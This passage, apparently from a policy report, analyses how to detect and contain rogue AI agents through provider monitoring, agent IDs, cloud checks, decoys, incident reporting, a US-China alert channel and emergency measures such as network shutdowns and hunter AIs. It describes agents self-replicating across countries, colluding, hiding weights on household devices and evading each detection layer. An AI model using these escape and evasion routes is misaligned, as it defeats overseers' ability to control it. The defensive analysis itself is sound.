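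Monitoring intrudes considerably on privacy, because providers have to scan personal conversations and business secrets. Customers who dislike this can switch to downloaded models, where no provider sees their activity. Heavier monitoring of hosted models could therefore reduce the share of agents that anyone monitors.

### Number plates for agents

Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, has led much of the work on helping people identify the agents they deal with. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare ways of identifying agents to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. An agent would carry a unique ID, which could link to a person or company responsible for it and to certificates stating, for example, which tools it can use and how much it may do without human approval.

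Each running copy of a model needs its own ID, because copies can have different users and behave differently. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, can't serve as this ID. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that all agents built from the same release share the same hash. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) expects deployers, the companies that run agents for users, to attach the IDs with developers' help. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) considers IDs most worthwhile where agents move money or contact people.

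Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate entrances to online services for agents. If a malicious program started spreading from agent to agent, a bank could close the agents' entrance and keep serving people. Agents might choose this entrance if it were faster and simpler than the website people use, but that incentive may not last, because agents are getting better at using ordinary websites.

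A public register could list agents and their owners. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for tiered registration modelled on company law, in which the basic tier gives each agent a unique identifier. The EU's existing register of AI systems is much weaker. It records that a system exists and who provides it, but does not control what the system does afterwards. It also leaves out agents whose uses are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, which is probably most of them. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk uses until at least December 2027.

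A rogue agent can leave off its ID or steal someone else's. IDs help against rogue agents only if services turn away agents without them, which requires telling agents from people and ordinary programs. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to do this, are unreliable. Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

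Tying every agent to a named person could also discourage whistleblowers and make people easier to harass. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the names and release them only when, for instance, a court needs them. Another option is an ID that proves a real person is responsible without revealing who. But if records of agents' activity leaked, criminals could use them to pick valuable targets.

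### Customers and workloads at computing companies

An agent running on a downloaded model still needs a computer, and if it rents one, the cloud company can check who is paying, as banks already must under "know your customer" rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report any who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Companies could also report workloads without reading their contents, by recording how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out.

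Such records would reveal when someone trains a frontier model, but not when someone runs a small one. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A single chip doing 400 trillion calculations a second would take about 8,000 years to do that many. The small Qwen model that copied itself across three countries in Palisade's experiment runs on one chip, so its workload would look like that of any small business using AI.

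The American government is also trying to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips through foreign data centres. A rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipping these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule would do little to stop a rogue agent from renting a single chip from a company that already has thousands.

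Even a good test for suspicious workloads would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 100,000 rented machines runs a rogue agent, and the test flags 99 per cent of those machines and 1 per cent of the rest. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, and the company renting out the machines would have to inspect many innocent customers' machines to find it. If the company also required a second independent signal of the same quality, perhaps a complaint from a hacked website, about one alarm in 11 would be real. With a third, about nine in ten would be. Combining weak signals can therefore replace many of these inspections, but whoever holds the combined records can track customers from one service to another.

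### Decoys and shared reports

Security researchers can place decoys inside a company's network, and they can also put fake, vulnerable-looking servers on the public internet. They can hide instructions in the server's text that only a language model would follow, which distinguishes an AI agent from an ordinary attack program, and time the replies to rule out a human. If one in every 100 vulnerable-looking machines were a decoy, an agent that attacked 100 at random would have a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one. An agent that earned money quietly, or attacked only one chosen target, would probably never touch a decoy. Decoys intrude very little on privacy, since honest people don't use them.

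Victims and providers can also share what they find. A company might report the address an intruder used and the commands it ran, so others can search their records for the same traces. National cyber security agencies or industry groups could run the exchange. The reports come after the damage, and they may contain customers' data unless someone removes it.

Companies may also fear that a report will lead to a lawsuit. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* says that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight. Courts could reduce that fear by being more lenient with developers that report incidents promptly than with those that hide them. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American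 experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts thought the two most promising were voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and considered mandatory audits among the least promising. They answered in early 2025, so the attacks of 2026 may have changed their minds.

### One agent, four layers

Someone might tell an agent to make money, copy itself and break into more computers. The agent starts on a cheap rented server and pays for a hosted model through its own account. The model provider can read its plans for the break-ins, but the server company sees only an ordinary small customer. Services that require ID may refuse to deal with it. If the agent attacks a decoy, the decoy's owner can report the agent's address to the server company, which can find out which model the agent uses and alert the model provider. The provider can then cut off every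 copy that uses the account.

If the agent runs on a downloaded model, no provider reads its requests. It probably has no trustworthy ID either, because the person who released the agent has no reason to attach one. Provider monitoring and IDs therefore tend to fail together. If the agent then moves from rented machines to hacked ones, customer checks fail too.

| Who could notice | Hosted model, own account | Hosted model, stolen key | Downloaded model, rented machine | Downloaded model, hacked machine |
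|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sees requests and account | Sees requests, but the account is the victim's | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |
| Services that check IDs | Can refuse it or trace its owner | May trace the wrong owner | Can only refuse it | Can only refuse it |
| Computing company | Sees a small customer | Sees a small customer | Sees a customer with one AI chip | Has no customer to check |
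| Decoys and incident reports | Catch attacks, miss quiet work | Catch attacks, miss quiet work | Catch attacks, miss quiet work | Catch attacks, miss quiet work |

Suppose each working layer has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching the agent in a given month. Four layers together would have about a 94 per cent chance of catching it that month, and two would have a 75 per cent chance. Over a year, even one layer would almost certainly catch it. But 50 per cent a month is probably far too optimistic for an agent that hides on a forgotten machine and attacks nobody.

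### Who has to report incidents

By December 2026 the EU, California and China all required some reports, and New York's law was about to take effect.

| Place | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
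| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| China | Operators of computer networks | Cyber security incidents above a set severity | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator |

The EU's duty comes from Article 55 of its AI Act and has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice adds firmer deadlines. Developers that sign it promise to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cyber security breach within five. Under the code, such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

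California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Legislators could fix this by extending the definition to cover unauthorised access to other people's computers.

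China goes furthest in requiring providers to monitor their users. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must act against users it finds breaking the law with it, keep records and report to the authorities. This gives the state a detailed view of what people ask AI models, which is a lot of privacy to give up to catch rogue agents. The rules also don't apply to organisations that use a model without offering it to the public.

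In all four places, the AI-specific duties fall on developers and providers. Someone who downloads a model and releases an agent has no such duty and would be unlikely to obey one, so the first report would normally have to come from a victim.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If an agent breaks into another country's infrastructure, the break-in may look like an attack by a foreign state. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) both report this agreement and a wider dialogue due to continue in November.

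By late November there was little public sign of a working channel between the US and China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said that it would carry direct alerts about serious incidents and that the two countries would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in either side's public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also hadn't said publicly what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asks, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

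Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would check this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

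Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs rules that require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and he thinks an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country is a likely trigger. Neither country fully meets his first condition, because California's reports go to a state office and China's deadlines are for cyber security incidents in general.

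The channel's speed would also depend on how quickly companies discovered what their agents had done. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the American government could have denied ordering an attack, but it could not have explained what had happened until OpenAI knew.

### How intrusive monitoring has to be

The argument for intrusive monitoring begins with downloaded models. Every layer of defence that doesn't inspect private machines works only if the agent uses someone else's service or attacks someone else's computer. As small models improve, an agent could prepare serious harm on a home computer without doing either. Signals from outside the machine would then be too weak to distinguish a rogue agent from a student's project, so someone would have to inspect the machine itself. Bostrom's case for global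 surveillance relies on similar reasoning.

This argument is strong if defenders have to catch every agent, but they may only need to slow most of them down. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent run on rented machines and double every 61 days, as in the earlier example. If the companies hosting 90 per cent of the copies removed them, the remaining 100 would take about 200 days to grow back to 1,000. Removing 99 per cent would set the agents back about 400 days. But if copies on hacked household devices doubled every three days, they would recover from a 90 per cent loss in ten days. Partial coverage is therefore quite effective against agents that have to pay for their computers, but nearly useless against agents that spread quickly by hacking devices.

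Monitoring may also deter people who would release an agent for profit, since a payment or a rented server could lead investigators to them. The trade in stolen access offers some evidence of how much partial monitoring hurts criminals. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. The average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, according to Infor.pl. Monitoring may have made accounts scarcer, or more criminals may simply want them.

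So far, monitoring seems to have interrupted the illicit trade in model access without making it expensive. IT-Administrator reports that criminal markets charge between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens, so an agent that used ten million would pay at most $250. The same markets also offer models with their safeguards removed.

Inspecting everyone's computers does not seem justified at present, because it would invade every owner's privacy to find agents that have yet to show they can support themselves. Companies could do more, with far less intrusion, by setting spending limits on their API keys and locking AI services they don't use, since in several of the thefts the intruders switched those services on themselves. The case for inspection would be stronger if one undetected agent could kill millions of people, because catching nine in ten would no longer be enough. Even then, it would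 make more sense to monitor the laboratories and DNA suppliers that such an agent would need than to search every home computer.

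## Emergency response and reserve defences

If monitoring fails, a rogue agent may be running in dozens of countries before anyone recognises it. Governments would then have to decide quickly what to switch off, even though hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on the same machines and networks as the agent.

### Fifty people and a robot insurgency

RAND, an American research organisation, rehearsed such a crisis four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour exercise, in which 11 to 14 people at a time played the president's senior advisers on the National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

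The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue agent, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible,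 such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Expecting to identify the attacker within a week may be optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The harm from a delay depends on how the agents spread. In a week, a population on rented machines that doubles every 61 days grows by only 8 per cent, which gives investigators time, while one on household devices that doubles every three days grows fivefold.

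The participants wanted to shut down only the infected or most vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. Private companies run many of these machines, and some of the robots come from abroad. A hijacked robot might also ignore a shutdown command, so some participants suggested building a physical switch into each one. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a communication channel the agents could not have compromised. The government would need experts who could analyse a hostile model quickly, but most people with those skills work for AI companies.

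Some thought it might be necessary to ask civilians to destroy dangerous devices themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck machines needed to end the crisis.

The RAND exercise provides some evidence about the government's readiness, because some of the participants had held the kind of post they were playing. They said the United States had not thought through a plan for responding to such an attack or built the means to carry out such a plan. The exercise is not evidence that agents could spread so widely, because RAND wrote that into the scenario.

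### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI system that has spread worldwide, threatens people on a huge scale and can survive without human maintenance.

The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes a voltage surge in wires and circuits. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy many small components. Inside a windowless building with metal walls, the field is only a tenth as strong, and the same conductor would pick up about 50 volts. Big data centres may have similar protection, so the agent's computers could survive a pulse that ruined the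 power grid and home electronics.

Vermeer doubts that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would be a workable defence, and the doubt seems justified. The field from one explosion reaches at least three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first few for the start of a war and retaliate. If the authorities knew which data centres the agent was using, they could cut off the power to those sites instead.

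The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the agent from spreading and coordinating its copies. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.

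A more practical target for a shutdown is the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, and an agent that had saved the numerical addresses would not need the names. Shutting the system down might therefore hinder people more than the agent.

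Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Even a very slow connection might be enough for some agents. At one kilobyte a second, the 50 kilobytes of text that define an OpenClaw agent would take 50 seconds to send, while a model a million times bigger would take about 19 months. Slowing the internet could therefore stop large models from copying themselves, but not stop agents that rent access to a model. Providers would have to cut those agents off separately.

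No form of internet shutdown would remove copies of a rogue AI that were already running. People would have to find them without the internet, while payments, traffic control and emergency services were also disrupted.

The third measure is to use AI against the agent. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies. "Digital vermin" would spread through the same machines and use up their computing power. If the vermin took half of that power and the agent therefore spread at half the speed, a population that had doubled every three days would double every six. Defenders could then stop its growth by removing about 11 per cent of the copies a day instead of 21 per cent.

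An AI agent used to hunt rogue agents would have an advantage over one running on scattered stolen machines, because the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres. But the hunter might need so much freedom to act that its owners could lose control of it too. It should run on a different model from its target, since copies of one model readily joined one another's attack in July 2026.

Vermeer considers AI tools that hunt rogue agents more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, though still highly speculative. He suggests that governments might use the tools first, then restrict the internet, and keep the pulse for a threat to human survival. The tools would have to be in place before an internet shutdown and able to work without new instructions, because their operators could not reach them afterwards.

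He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so prevention and planning with other countries matter more. His conclusion is persuasive for a threat that has already spread across the world. His paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing a network or switching off one data centre, which would probably be enough for many smaller incidents.

### Matching the response to the danger

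*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes a graded plan for incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly. The plan treats accidents differently from deliberate resistance by an AI system.

In an accident, AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people could intervene. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers to interrupt this, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. People can reset the breakers quickly. Against a system that is resisting, he wants officials to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they are sure the danger is over.

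| Severity | If an AI system is resisting | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no more than one data centre affected | Watch it closely, isolate it, use defensive AI | Automatic shut-off, compulsory human approval |
| Class 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Close networks, deny it computers, respond with other countries | Regulators order shutdowns and divide national networks |
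| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Switch off power and production | Several countries shut down systems together |

A Class 2 response could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve it for a system about to take power from humanity. He suggests moving to a higher class when the incident's damage is about as great as the damage the response would do.

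Past damage is a poor guide, however, if the agent is growing quickly. The alarm may also be false, or the shutdown may not work. A better rule is to shut systems down if

p × q × D > C,

where p is the chance that the threat is real, q is the chance that the shutdown stops it, D is the damage still to come and C is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose a week without a national network costs $50 billion and has an even chance of preventing $1 trillion of damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if officials are more than 10 per cent sure that the threat is real. If better backups cut the cost to $10 billion, 2 per cent is enough. This supports Gruetzemacher's argument that resilience makes leaders more willing to act. It also means they would act on more false alarms, though each would do less harm.

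Containing the agent doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that splits its weights among thousands of household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the agent when governments begin relaxing their restrictions. Defenders could run computers in a limited "safe mode" while they searched for hidden weights and programs, but the surest remedy would be to replace the equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely. He thinks hunter AI would be more useful at this stage than during the initial emergency, when cutting off power or networks would work faster.

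He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if anyone tampers with them. That would stop an agent from disabling the breaker, but it would also let anyone easily cause disruption by tampering with it. The design therefore seems much better suited to an AI data centre than to a hospital's network.

The plan's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover how to detect an incident or tell an accident from resistance, although the choice of response depends on both. The July agents would have been hard to classify because they didn't set out to escape human control but kept finding ways past barriers.

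*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks contained no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that governments had no shared way to analyse the risk. It recommends that developers set firm rules for escalation and practise them regularly. Such rules are meant for cases like OpenAI's alarm of June 2026. It also recommends that governments protect employees who report dangers and consider making incident reports compulsory.

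### Who may operate a defensive AI

A plan to hunt down rogue agents needs an organisation that can legally carry it out. otto.barten and Martin compare five forms a defensive AI could take, each with the powers of an existing kind of institution.

| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Few powers elsewhere |
| Police | Act against crimes on its country's territory | Must wait for a crime; no powers abroad |
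| Army | Act against foreign systems | Usually barred from acting against its own citizens; may start a war |
| Security service | Work secretly at home or abroad | Discovery may cause a conflict |
| Sovereign | Do whatever the constitution allows the state to do | May lack democratic consent |

The "sovereign" would either take over the functions of a state or closely advise its leader. It would have the widest powers, but few people would give an AI system control of the state to protect themselves from an AI takeover.

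In Palisade's experiment, a model spread from Canada to three other countries. If it had really escaped, a Canadian police AI could have dealt with the Canadian copy but would have needed help from three foreign governments for the rest. A Canadian military AI might have been able to reach every copy, but only by attacking computers in friendly countries. Joint police action, as in the Emotet case, would be far safer, but governments would have to prepare it in advance to keep up with an agent that spreads within hours.

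A hunter AI that spreads by itself fits none of these forms well, because it may enter a machine before anyone knows who owns the machine or where it is. Consent from owners could solve part of the problem. For instance, a cloud company's contracts could allow a defensive AI to inspect and stop any machine the company rents out. Even a private company's system could then lawfully act on a large share of the world's rented computers, though not on hacked television boxes.

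otto.barten and Martin say that the first four forms would have to be reliably aligned with a country's political leaders. This would keep the AI from acting on its own, but a system that obeyed its leaders perfectly would also help them if they turned it against their opponents. It would be safer to require approval from several institutions, such as a court and a parliamentary committee, for anything beyond an agreed list of emergency measures. The approval would have to come quickly, or the agent could spread further while officials deliberated.

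### Whether safeguards could stop a superintelligence

All these plans assume that defenders can keep some systems out of the agent's control. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, hypothesise that this may be possible even against a superintelligence, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics.

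Their main example is a secret message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As they assume AIvan is more and more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt stronger encryption. Finally, the defenders use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. No attacker can break it, however intelligent. If AIvan intercepts five scrambled letters, one possible key turns them into "north" and another into "south", and AIvan can't tell from the letters which is right.

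AIvan could still try to steal the key or talk someone into revealing it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who don't claim that any defence is perfect, want each safeguard to slow the attacker and increase the risk of detection, so that defenders have a chance to respond.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm reached computers that were not connected to the internet, and people can be tricked into bypassing encryption or shielding. If humans could do this, a superintelligence presumably could too.

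The objection is strong against anyone who thinks present safeguards are good enough, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Stuxnet got in because people carried data between machines, for example on USB sticks, not because it broke a law of physics. A machine that accepts no data from outside would have been much harder to infect. But such a machine is of little use for most work, and an attacker needs only one weak point in how people use a system, even if its mathematics is sound. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for simple devices with a single job. Gruetzemacher gives two examples: a switch that people must operate by hand to shut down a power station, and a robot whose hardware stops working unless humans regularly renew its permission.

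The critic agrees that requiring several people to approve a dangerous action is promising, but doubts that this could protect everything that matters. Suppose an AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each person, and every dangerous action needs five approvals. Each attempt would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If the AI made one attempt at each of 1,000 sites, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and with 100,000 sites the chance would be about 63 per cent. This supports the critic's suggestion that fewer people and places should have access to weapons and critical controls.

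Protecting all these sites could take years, which may be too long if AI improves suddenly, and it may not help against weapons that nobody has yet imagined. But the critic also sees a great advantage in safeguards at the target, which would work no matter who released the agent, even if it ran on an open-weight model.

### What governments have prepared

By December 2026 governments had parts of an emergency response, including incident-reporting rules and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing, the kind of link participants in RAND's exercise had wanted. Britain's response to the PHP flaws shows that a government can selectively disconnect its own systems. Doing the same to thousands of private companies, some of them abroad, would be much harder.

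No complete plan is publicly known, though secret ones may exist. Gruetzemacher wrote in May 2026 that the public could not tell whether American emergency plans would survive a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure. He also said that no state had acted on research into feeding people after such a catastrophe. His assessment and RAND's two studies of preparedness predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether the attack prompted governments to do more.

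Rivalry between states could push governments to prepare better. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War, when a country that could survive a nuclear strike and retaliate had less reason to strike first. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that could withstand a rival's lead in AI would have less need to race recklessly or to sabotage the rival's projects, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

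The Rideout strategy is aimed at states, and it could make rogue agents harder to stop. A data centre with its own power supply and many network connections is hard for an enemy to disable, but also hard for the authorities to disable if a rogue agent is running inside. Governments could reduce this conflict by requiring every such site to have a shut-off that its staff can operate by hand and nobody can override remotely.

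Resilience may also pay for itself. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life and argues that countries should maximise AI's benefits minus the cost of these accidents. A country that gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $60 billion to accidents does worse than one that gains $80 billion and loses $20 billion. This argument could persuade a finance ministry that doubts a rogue superintelligence will ever exist, because backups and manual controls also help with ordinary failures. It is a weaker argument for defences that only a catastrophe would require, such as food reserves for a month without electricity.

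Unannounced drills would show how much of this preparation works. For example, a government could ask a cloud company to disconnect one data centre, and see how long that took and whether the hospitals and banks that used it could carry on. RAND also plans to repeat its exercise, this time giving participants the capabilities they lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If they still couldn't agree on a response, better technology alone would not be enough.
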